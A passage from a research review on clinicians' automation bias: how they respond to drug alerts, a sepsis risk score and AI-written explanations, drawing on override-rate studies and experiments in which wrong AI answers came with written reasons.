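One result complicates the view that these habits are separate. Students whose aid gave false alarms were also worse at following the target while the aid was silent, probably because they kept glancing at the gauge. They didn't need to check it then, because this aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people dismiss the whole aid as error-prone. If doctors' irritation with alerts spread to other hospital software in this way, they would trust drafts less, but the experiment didn't test this because each student had only one aid.

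### When checking takes too long

Besides learning, the case that the error is old rests on the effort of checking. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies in which people could have done the task by hand and could have checked the machine's output. They found automation bias also in people with a single task, usually a diagnosis, when checking the machine's answer was mentally demanding. Most researchers in the field had thought that the bias arises when people juggle several tasks. By this account, a doctor who has only one draft to review and plenty of time is still at risk if the draft is hard to check.

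The review's evidence is only suggestive, because just 6 of its 40 studies were in healthcare and few reported whether people made significantly more errors than a comparison group. Lyell and colleagues found a contrary result when they gave medical students prescribing software with faulty alerts. Neither harder cases nor interruptions changed the number of errors due to automation bias, which surprised the researchers. However, an alert isn't necessarily harder to check in a complicated case, and all the students had the same drug reference on the screen.

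On this account, drafts could be worse than alerts simply because they contain more claims. An alert about a gabapentin dose contains one, which the doctor can check against one blood result. A discharge summary might contain forty. At half a minute each, checking them all takes 20 minutes, and if that prevents an expected eight minutes of harm, she would be right not to do it. She would do better to check only the five statements about drugs and kidneys. That takes two and a half minutes, and if those statements account for three-quarters of the expected harm, it prevents six minutes of harm. A table with forty entries would pose the same problem, so the problem comes from the draft's length rather than its style.

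### Reasons that a reader can check

The main argument that written reasons help is that doctors can check them. A doctor who doubts a 31% risk score can't tell whether the software used the latest blood test, so she can check the number only by working out the risk herself. With a written reason, she can compare its claim about the patient with the chart. A radiology trial in which step-by-step reasons did well supports this view, but Vasconcelos and colleagues give the fullest account of when reasons should work.

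Vasconcelos and colleagues were responding to earlier experiments in which people who saw an AI's explanation accepted its mistakes about as often as people who saw only its answer, or more often. Some researchers had concluded that people are bound to overrely on AI, but this group thought the explanations had saved nobody any work. In one experiment, checking the AI's answer to a reading question meant reading an explanation that took about as much effort as the passage itself. In another, people estimated the calories in photographed food, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient, which they then had to judge and add up. A person who can check an explanation only by doing most of the task again can do the task, check the explanation with about the same effort, or agree with no effort, and many will agree. An explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking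 much easier than doing the task.

To test this, they ran five experiments on 731 online workers, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in a pilot. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a participant could find the mistake by following it.

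In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit, though the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. Overreliance fell in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, where solving the maze unaided was tedious but following a line was still easy. Overall accuracy also rose. This matters because an explanation could reduce overreliance just by making people agree with the AI less, so that they reject good advice along with bad. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this result in an earlier study of designs that force people to think, for instance by making them wait for the AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

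The second experiment replaced the highlighted line with a list of written steps (left, up, right, up and so on). The list contained the same information, but participants had to trace it through the maze themselves. They overrelied more than people who saw the line, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. The third experiment included a version that made the error more obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people don't go along with an answer once they can see that it is wrong.

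Two more experiments tested whether people were weighing costs against benefits. In one, overreliance in the largest mazes fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the other, participants chose between a larger payment for working with the AI's suggestion alone and a smaller one for working with an explanation too. They gave up about 17 more credits, out of 100, for the highlighted line in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for the line than for the written list.

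### Why a written reason may still be hard to check

The written explanation was the one that failed in these experiments. The experiments support giving reasons that are easy to check, and prose is often a poor way to do that. Suppose the draft explains that the patient's kidney function "remained normal, in keeping with good fluid intake and a mild infection". The sentence gives two reasons, but the doctor still has to open the blood results to check it, as she would if it gave none. Quoting the creatinine value and the day of the test would spare her that, but a table could give the same two facts, and a risk score could display the date of the blood test it used.

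The written list is also weak evidence against the worry about fluent prose. People were no more likely to accept wrong exits with the list than with the suggestion alone, but a list of directions has no persuasive style. Vasconcelos and colleagues also deliberately removed things that might build trust. They called the system "the AI", called its answers suggestions and told participants nothing about its accuracy. That was sensible for testing how people weigh effort against benefits, but it left out most of what worries people who blame prose.

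A harder problem is that the maze experiments used what the researchers call "perfect" explanations, in which every wrong exit came with a line through a wall. A language model that misjudges a patient's kidney function might write "creatinine 0.9 mg/dL, day 6", inventing a recent result that looks normal. The doctor could then discover the error only by opening the chart, and she might decide from the detail that she didn't need to. Reasons can help in the way the experiments suggest only if a wrong answer comes with a visibly wrong reason, and nobody can guarantee that for generated text. A link to the actual blood result would come closer, because the model would not be writing the evidence.

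The stakes were also low. Participants in most of the experiments earned four dollars for 20 minutes, and their answers affected no patients. The researchers' own reasoning implies that doctors should check more carefully because more depends on the answer, but doctors also have less time. An admission can also be summarized in many acceptable ways, while a maze has only one right exit.

### What divides the three views

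Neither opposing view fully rules out the worry about prose. People who think the error is old have to accept that fluent text misled physicians who had spent 20 hours learning to evaluate it. They also think doctors learn to over-rely on output when they don't notice its errors, and smooth writing may be one reason they miss them. They can still argue that doctors would learn the same habit from any output that was usually right and whose mistakes were hard to notice.

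Even if written reasons help, they can also persuade readers who don't check them. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that explanations occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. Timing may also matter. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians deferred especially strongly to a language model's explanation when they saw it before forming their own judgment.

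The remaining disagreement is about four factual questions. The second allows the clearest test, because the wrong answer stays the same and only its form changes. The fourth matters most to hospitals but is harder to interpret, since a low rate of caught errors could be due to persuasive prose, a reliable tool or a slow records system.

| Question | If fluent prose is a new hazard | If the error is old | If written reasons help |
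|---|---|---|---|
| Do clinicians follow alerts and risk scores about as often as those outputs deserve? | Only partly, because the form of an output also affects trust | Roughly, allowing for workload and poor feedback | Only roughly, because they can't see why a particular output is wrong |
| Does a wrong answer mislead more people with a written explanation than as a bare score? | Yes | No, about the same number | No, fewer, if the explanation is quick to check |
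| Do confident wording, length and citations raise trust when accuracy stays the same? | Yes, substantially | Somewhat, as they do with human authors | Wording and length may, but citations help readers who open them |
| How many errors do clinicians catch in drafts? | Few, even when they have time to check | It depends on how common errors are and how long checking takes | More when the draft shows the evidence for each claim |

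## How clinicians respond to alerts and risk scores

Clinicians dismiss most alerts. If they also sign most AI-written drafts, fluent writing may explain the difference, but that depends on whether the alerts deserved a better response. A doctor who dismisses a warning about something she already knows loses only a few seconds. If most overrides are like that, clinicians never trusted alerts too little, and there is much less of a difference in trust to attribute to fluent writing.

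### How often clinicians override alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of the alerts that appear when clinicians order drugs. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of warnings that two drugs may be dangerous together. They estimate that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but the estimate is within the range that Poly and colleagues give for the same kind of alert, 56.3% to 95.6%.

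The override rate depends a good deal on which alerts researchers count. The 46.2% figure comes from a study by Nanji and colleagues in a teaching hospital and covers six kinds of alert. Clinicians in that study overrode 73.3% of the allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, according to HealthExec's *75% of medication alert overrides pose harm to patients*.

Labeling a danger as severe doesn't seem to help much. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers in another large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 interaction alerts that the software classed as very severe. But when pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides, they made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the cases they reviewed. In the rest, they apparently saw nothing that the prescriber needed to change.

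### Why most alerts are false

Dangerous drug orders are rare, so even a fairly accurate alert is wrong most of the time. Suppose 1% of orders are dangerous, and the software warns about 80% of the dangerous orders (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of the safe ones (its specificity). Out of 10,000 orders, it would warn about 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about 93% of its warnings would be false.

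| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| No alert | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 alerts are true, or about 7.5%. In general, if p is the share of orders that are dangerous, the share of alerts that are true is

(p × sensitivity) ÷ (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

Catching more of the dangerous orders barely raises the share of alerts that are true. With a sensitivity of 100%, 100 of 1,090 alerts would be true, or 9%. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would cut the false alerts from 990 to 99, and 45% of alerts would then be true. The software would need more information about each patient to reach that specificity. In the hospital with the very severe alerts, the researchers traced false ones partly to missing patient details, such as ECG measurements, and partly to a time window that was too wide. About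 half of all the very severe alerts were for a combination of two kinds of blood thinner, and a wide window would flag a patient who was only switching from one to the other.

The same table shows why an override rate is a poor measure of harm. A doctor who read all 1,070 alerts, acted on the 80 true ones and overrode the rest would have an override rate of 92.5%. A doctor who read none of them and followed 80 at random would have the same rate, but would override about 74 of the 80 true alerts.

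Hospitals can make alerts more believable by removing unimportant ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes primary care practices where a filter had removed many unimportant drug interaction alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, about twice the share that the pooled estimate implies. These practices may have differed from others in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

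### Kidney alerts and allergy alerts

Researchers judge whether overrides were appropriate by reviewing patients' charts and comparing the clinician's reason with a set of criteria. The most common reasons in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed were that the clinician would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Chart reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

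Clinicians are nearly always right when they override allergy warnings. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) analyzed more than 150,000 of these warnings in one health system. Clinicians overrode 81% of inpatient warnings and 77% of outpatient warnings, and independent reviewers agreed with more than 96% of the overrides.

Nanji and colleagues also studied outpatients, and Poly and colleagues list the results for eight types of alert, including these six.

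| What the alert was about | Overridden | Appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| An allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| A duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| A substitute from the approved drug list | 85.0% | 57% |
| The patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| The patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| A drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. In a hospital study by the same group, reviewers considered about 60% of all overrides appropriate, but only 2.2% of those for kidney alerts.

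In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) looked at why doctors override kidney alerts like the one in the invented pneumonia case. Poly and colleagues report that doctors in that study overrode 78.2% of alerts and that 29.4% of the overrides were appropriate. In one intensive care study, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts and reviewers agreed with 87.5% of the overrides, while in another, reviewers agreed with only 27%.

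A plausible reason for the difference between allergy and kidney alerts is that the doctor and the software have different information. When an alert warns of a penicillin allergy, the doctor may know that the patient took penicillin last year without trouble, which the software has no record of. When an alert warns of failing kidneys, the software has the latest blood test, which the doctor may not have opened. The fact that a patient has taken the same dose for years is therefore a good reason to dismiss an allergy alert but not a kidney alert.

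These judgments are less certain than the percentages suggest. Reviewers within a study usually agreed very well, but different studies used different criteria. Two studies of outpatients from 2009 to 2011 found that clinicians overrode about 60% of interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 12% of the overrides appropriate in one study and 68% in the other, even though the second study examined the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, whom one would expect to do worse.

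The hospital figures allow a rough estimate of how far clinicians under-trust alerts. Out of 100 alerts, clinicians overrode about 73 and accepted 27. If 40% of the overrides were inappropriate, clinicians failed to act on about 29 alerts that called for action. Assuming they were right to accept all 27 of the others, they acted on slightly under half of the alerts that called for action. This is a serious shortfall, but a much smaller one than the override rate might suggest.

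The HealthExec headline goes further and claims that 75% of overrides pose harm to patients. The figure for inappropriate overrides was 40%, and the 75% seems to come from certain kinds of alert, such as those about kidneys, where most overrides were inappropriate. Inappropriate overrides also don't always injure patients. Among those described in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, 28.5% raised the risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure and 21.5% the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. Few researchers have studied whether patients then came to harm. Only 5 of the 44 studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues assessed clinical outcomes. Poly and colleagues found 5 studies out of 23 that evaluated harm from drugs, and report that this harm increased with inappropriate overrides in all five.

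### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

People usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a term that covers at least two ideas. The first is overload, in which a clinician receives more information than she has the time or attention to sort, so she misses some of what matters. The second is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect as she gets used to it. A hospital should remove uninformative alerts if the cause is overload, but it could retire old alerts or change how they look if the cause is desensitization.

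In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both ideas on records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and almost 1.3 million reminders, for instance that a patient was due for a vaccine or a cancer screening.

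There were too many alerts for the researchers to read each one and judge whether it was useful, so they counted repeats, meaning alerts that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. They assumed that a repeat rarely gives the clinician new information. For a typical clinician, 26.2% of reminders and 31.8% of drug alerts were repeats.

There was some evidence that overload makes clinicians less likely to accept reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients they saw and the number of visits made no detectable difference.

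If the first of these associations is causal, adding a reminder can reduce the number that clinicians act on. For example, a clinician who sees three reminders at each of 100 visits and accepts 20% of them, about the typical rate in the study, acts on 60. With a fourth reminder at every visit, her acceptance rate falls to 14%, and she acts on 56 out of 400, four fewer than before.

However, the study compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders per visit may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, not fewer. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this was due to something they didn't measure, such as having patients who take many drugs.

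The drug alert data were less informative because clinicians accepted so few alerts (0.9% among nurse practitioners and 0.2% among physicians) that the rate could hardly fall. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. They may have stopped reading the alerts, or they may have made a decision about the patient and seen no reason to change it.

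To test for desensitization, the researchers tracked whether clinicians accepted six new reminders less often over time. Only one showed an early peak and then a decline. It was a reminder to give flu vaccines to patients over 65, and acceptance probably fell because more of these patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere later in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization, and none was a drug alert. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study of alerts that asked clinicians to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with desensitization.

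Ancker and colleagues raise a third possibility, which psychologists call probability matching. People tend to act on an unreliable signal about as often as it is correct. With the false-alert figures above, a clinician who did this without reading the alerts would follow about 7.5% of them, like the second imaginary doctor. Her override rate would match the rate of false alerts, but she would still miss most of the real dangers.

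Most research on alert fatigue does not define it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition. That review measured fatigue by the number of alerts, so a hospital with many alerts would have a fatigue problem even if its clinicians handled every one well. Only three of the 22 reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

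Ray and colleagues point out that clinicians who were tired of alerts in general should override all kinds at similar rates. In the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, override rates ranged from 24.4%, for warnings that a drug may interact with a whole class of drugs, to 85.0%, so the clinicians evidently distinguished between kinds, even if they often chose badly. Ray and colleagues propose to speak of fatigue only when appropriate responses fall from an earlier level and stay down, and nothing else explains the drop. Nobody has yet validated this measure, but it would at least separate clinicians worn down by alerts from those who thought little of them from the start. A participant quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* belongs to the second group, saying there was "no fatigue involved" because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective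 that staff didn't rely on them.

### A sepsis score in hundreds of hospitals

High override rates for alerts don't show that clinicians dismiss risk scores as well, because a doctor doesn't accept or override a score. She may look at it and give it some weight, but no record shows how much.

One of the most widely used scores estimates the risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the first version in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the score on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and reported an area under the curve of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). This is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Chance would give 0.5, and perfect ranking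 would give 1.

Hospitals usually turn the score into an alert by choosing a threshold. At the threshold in the Michigan study, the model triggered alerts for 18% of patients, and 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to Patient Safety Solutions. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or about two-thirds, according to a press summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), so doctors could not safely take the absence of an alert to mean that a patient did not have sepsis.

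Epic had reported much better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that the company's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the same measure at other hospitals, so the score did slightly worse than chance in at least one place.

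Epic has since replaced its sepsis prediction model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. The new version did better than the old one in all four, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. According to Epic, 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the old one.

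The better model still produces mostly false alarms. When the threshold was low enough to flag 60% of sepsis cases in advance, 13% to 26% of flagged patients later developed sepsis, so clinicians would have to examine four to eight patients to find one case. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. For any single high reading, the chance of sepsis within the next four hours was 2% to 4%.

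A low score is also less reassuring than it seems, because sepsis is uncommon. Between 97% and 99% of patients below the threshold didn't develop it, compared with 94% to 98% of all patients in the analysis. At Michigan, about 2% of patients below the threshold developed sepsis, compared with about 4% of all patients.

The same risk score can mean different things at different hospitals. To flag 60% of cases, Michigan would need a threshold of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need 37. A doctor who moved from Atlanta to Michigan and kept judging scores by her old threshold would ignore many patients she ought to see. Her mistake would come from the difference between the hospitals, not from how persuasive the score was.

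Given these results, a high score is a good reason to visit a patient, since the model often flagged patients before clinicians had ordered antibiotics or tests for infection. The typical lead ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across health systems. But most flagged patients don't have sepsis, so the score alone is a poor reason to start treatment. A clinician who examines a flagged patient and finds nothing wrong has responded correctly, although an observer who counted treatments would record that the clinician ignored the software.

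Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy, not how clinicians used it. Better evidence of how people respond to a bare rating comes from an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 clinicians ratings from a deliberately biased model, and the clinicians' accuracy fell. This suggests that clinicians do not generally ignore numbers from a machine.

As in the ChatGPT trial with planted errors, the fall in accuracy doesn't by itself prove that the clinicians trusted the model too much. But the experiment does show that a machine can mislead clinicians without writing sentences. An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had shown this with even shorter outputs, when radiologists followed wrong mammogram codes.

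### Alerts that people followed too readily

Alerts can also mislead. In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students followed most alerts, whether true or false. Clinicians in hospitals dismiss most alerts, even though they appear in the same kind of plain box.

The students made 320 prescribing errors without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with faulty ones, counting every kind of mistake, including slips in copying out an order. Each condition covered the same number of cases, so the correct alerts prevented 188 errors and the faulty ones added 277. At these rates, a system would prevent more errors than it added if it was faulty in fewer than about 40% of cases. That threshold is a poor guide to real hospitals, where most orders are safe, because every case in the experiment contained a dangerous drug.

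Experienced doctors can also make this mistake. Lyell and colleagues describe an experiment by Goddard and colleagues in which general practitioners chose prescriptions for invented patients and then saw a computer's advice. Some changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after bad advice.

The students followed alerts that a hospital doctor would probably have dismissed, partly because they were inexperienced. Most rated their own knowledge of medicines as no better than fair. They also had no reason to think that most alerts could be ignored. The researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but sometimes wrong, and each case produced at most one planned alert. Half of the planned alerts were false, but nobody told the students afterward which ones. By contrast, the clinicians whom Ancker and colleagues studied typically received about 1,000 drug alerts a year, as well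 as more than 4,000 reminders. This fits the account that clinicians learn how to treat an output from its track record.

Effort probably mattered too. The students were instructed to leave out a dangerous drug and did not have to find a replacement. On a ward, a doctor who removes a drug still has to treat the patient's pain or infection, so she must choose another treatment and perhaps call a colleague, whereas overriding the alert may take one click on "will monitor".

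The students gave different reasons for rejecting false and true alerts. Many said they rejected a false alert because they had looked in the drug reference and found no such problem. When they rejected a true one, they often wrote that the drug treated the patient's condition or that the patient regularly took it. One typed "patient usual dose", which the doctor in the pneumonia case might also say about gabapentin.

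### Ignored alerts and signed drafts

Clinicians on hospital wards do respond differently to alerts than to AI-written text. They reject about four in five interaction alerts, and no plausible correction to that figure would show that they generally accept them. But this is weak evidence that people distrust short outputs and trust prose, because alerts are mostly false and many overrides are appropriate. Clinicians also made errors by following bare codes, ratings and warning boxes when they had no history of false alarms with them.

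At the hospital with the very severe interaction alerts, prescribers overrode 88.2% of the alerts but accepted 79.2% of the recommendations pharmacists made after reviewing overrides. The pharmacists made a recommendation for only about 3 in every 100 overrides they reviewed, so a doctor who received one had good reason to think it mattered. Because the alerts and recommendations differed in sender and likely relevance as well as wording, the gap doesn't show that doctors find a person's explanation more persuasive than an alert box. Comparisons between alerts and AI-written drafts have the same problem, since those differ in as many ways.

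Alerts and AI-written drafts also differ in which response is easier. A hurried doctor can dismiss an alert with a click and a standard reason, which takes less effort than changing the treatment. With a draft, signing is easier than opening the chart to correct it. A doctor who does whatever takes less effort will therefore override the alert and sign the draft, whatever she thinks of the software.

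Prose may still add to overreliance. Override rates can't show whether it does, because no hospital presents the same wrong claim to some doctors as an alert and to others as a paragraph. Given these rates, though, it is unsafe to attribute the whole gap between responses to alerts and responses to drafts to persuasive writing.

Kidney alerts show most clearly that distrust and trust of software can both come from not checking the patient's latest blood test. In several studies, reviewers judged most overrides of these alerts inappropriate. A doctor who overrides a gabapentin warning may seem too suspicious of the software, and one who signs the AI-written sentence "kidney function remained normal" may seem too trusting, but both have continued the same dose without opening the test results.

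## Whether written explanations make wrong answers more convincing than bare scores

Experiments can test the effect of written explanations more directly than override rates can, because researchers can keep an AI's answer the same, right or wrong, and vary what accompanies it. In the largest experiment, people without medical training accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with written reasons. Results for doctors conflict, and the trial with the most reassuring result had little chance of detecting harm.

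### One diagnosis in four formats

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; revised version published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin condition from a photograph. Some participants saw the diagnosis with only a confidence score. Others saw a heat map coloring the parts of the photograph that most influenced the AI, three photographs of similar cases with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

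Image-recognition models made all the diagnoses. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, then wrote reasons for each finished diagnosis, even when the diagnosis was wrong. The quality of the diagnoses therefore didn't depend on the format, which is necessary for a fair test of written explanations.

In the first of two studies, 623 people with no medical background each judged whether the spots in 12 photographs were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or ordinary moles. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Participants judged every photograph both with and without the AI, and were right 69.7% of the time without it and 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each format.

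| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026), an article about the journal version, gives the same figures for the score and the written explanation when the AI was wrong.

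This is the best evidence so far that prose adds to overreliance. But people who saw only a score still lost 14.6 points, about 70% of what people with written explanations lost. Xu and colleagues estimate the extra loss with written explanations at 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3), so it could be close to zero. Similar photographs, which contain no prose, also seem to have had a smaller effect in the same direction.

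Written explanations still gave the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was right five times in six. Compared with the score alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. At those rates, lay people do better with the explanation if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats all errors as equal, but mistaking a melanoma for a mole is much worse than the reverse.

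The explanations misled people even though, according to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely described features that were not there. In one case, the AI had mistaken an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation given was that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a person who checked the photograph would have seen an uneven shape. The reason therefore seemed sound, and only someone who knew how irregular a harmless mole can be would have realized that it didn't settle the diagnosis.

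Lay people also seemed to pay little attention to how good an explanation was. Three dermatologists had rated all the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI's diagnosis was correct but the explanation was rated low, people did 11.7 points better with written explanations than with heat maps, even though those explanations gave them little reason to accept the diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, written explanations made people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they were correct.

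Xu and colleagues mention that their instructions to GPT-4V may have produced a confident tone. Part of the 6.5 points could therefore come from that tone rather than from the reasons in the text.

### Physicians who had little accuracy to lose

In the second study, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw only a photograph, without the patient's history, and typed up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

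Wrong advice made no detectable difference to the physicians' accuracy in any format. Right advice raised the share of correct first choices by 21.5 points overall, by 25.8 points for physicians who saw the score alone and 17.7 for those who saw a written explanation. The difference of 8.1 points wasn't statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points in favor of the score to 4.4 in favor of the explanation. Zewe writes in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, but this is true only of the averages.

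Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, calls the physicians' expertise a firewall against wrong advice. That is hard to judge from the preprint, because the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so their accuracy could have dropped by 11.5 points at most. Lay people, who had only two answers to choose from, started near 70%, which left much more room for a drop.

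A rough calculation shows how little the trial could reveal. If nearly all of the overall 21.5-point rise in accuracy came from the photographs that the AI got right, accuracy on those rose by about 27 points. The physicians would have been wrong about 88.5% of them on their own, so they changed a wrong first choice to the AI's right one about three times in ten. If they couldn't tell good advice from bad and switched just as often when the AI was wrong, they would have given up three in ten of their correct answers on the photographs it got wrong. Their accuracy on those would have dropped from 11.5% to about 8%.

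That is a fall of 3.5 points among physicians who had no ability to spot the AI's errors. Each of them saw only two or three photographs with a wrong AI diagnosis. Unaided, all 153 physicians together would have diagnosed about 44 of those correctly, or 11 for each format. Losing three or four correct diagnoses out of 11 would be easy to mistake for chance. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have relied on the AI too much without affecting the result.

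Other results give some support to the idea that the physicians were careful. When all three of the diagnoses they could enter were counted, their accuracy rose by 43.5 points, about twice the rise for first choices. They evidently often listed the AI's suggestion without putting it first, which is sensible when they can't verify it. Written explanations also made their confidence match their accuracy more closely, which is useful because a physician who knows she is unsure can ask a dermatologist. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong.

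### Whether the trial shows that expertise protects

Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of training from that of the task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers called a participant deferential if all of her correct answers were on photographs that the AI also got right. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, and that people who knew less about skin disease were also more likely to be deferential.

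The "deferential" label mixes deference with lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of getting all of the AI's two or three wrong photographs wrong as well, and she would then usually be labeled deferential. A more skilled person is less likely to get the label, whatever she thinks of the AI. Xu and colleagues also report that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's answer, but part of that finding follows from how the label is defined.

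It is still plausible that expertise protects people. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that an expert can compare an AI's reasons with what she already knows, whereas a less experienced person takes the reasons as part of the evidence. In the melanoma example, a dermatologist would know that harmless moles can be lopsided. But it is odd to find this protection among primary care physicians, who recognize about one in nine of these conditions from a photograph and so aren't experts at this task.

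### When the AI answers first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. In half of the conditions, participants committed to their own answer first. In the other half, they saw the AI's answer with the photograph, then reconsidered after the researchers hid the AI's answer.

Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share the researchers classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI answered first, the largest increase for any format. Columbia DBMI describes the same pattern in the published paper. Xu and colleagues interpret it as a sign of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and conclude that physicians resist wrong explanations less if they haven't yet formed a view.

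The flaw in the label matters less here because the physicians who saw the AI first were chosen at random, so both groups should have been about equally skilled. But with four formats and two orders, each combination had only about 19 physicians, so 19 points is about four people. For lay people, the average increase across formats was 8.4 points and was not statistically significant.

The order also made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either study. If seeing the AI first makes people follow it more, they gain when it is right and lose when it is wrong, so average accuracy can hide the losses when the AI is mostly right. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

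Showing the AI's answer early may help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on older diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely did so afterward. A doctor who has already settled on pneumonia may dismiss a correct suggestion of heart failure. Zewe describes a compromise in which the doctor records a hypothesis and the AI then lists other conditions to consider.

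When an AI drafts a document, it always answers before the physician does. If the 19-point difference is real, written reasons are riskiest for physicians in that order, but Xu and colleagues tested diagnoses rather than drafted documents.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

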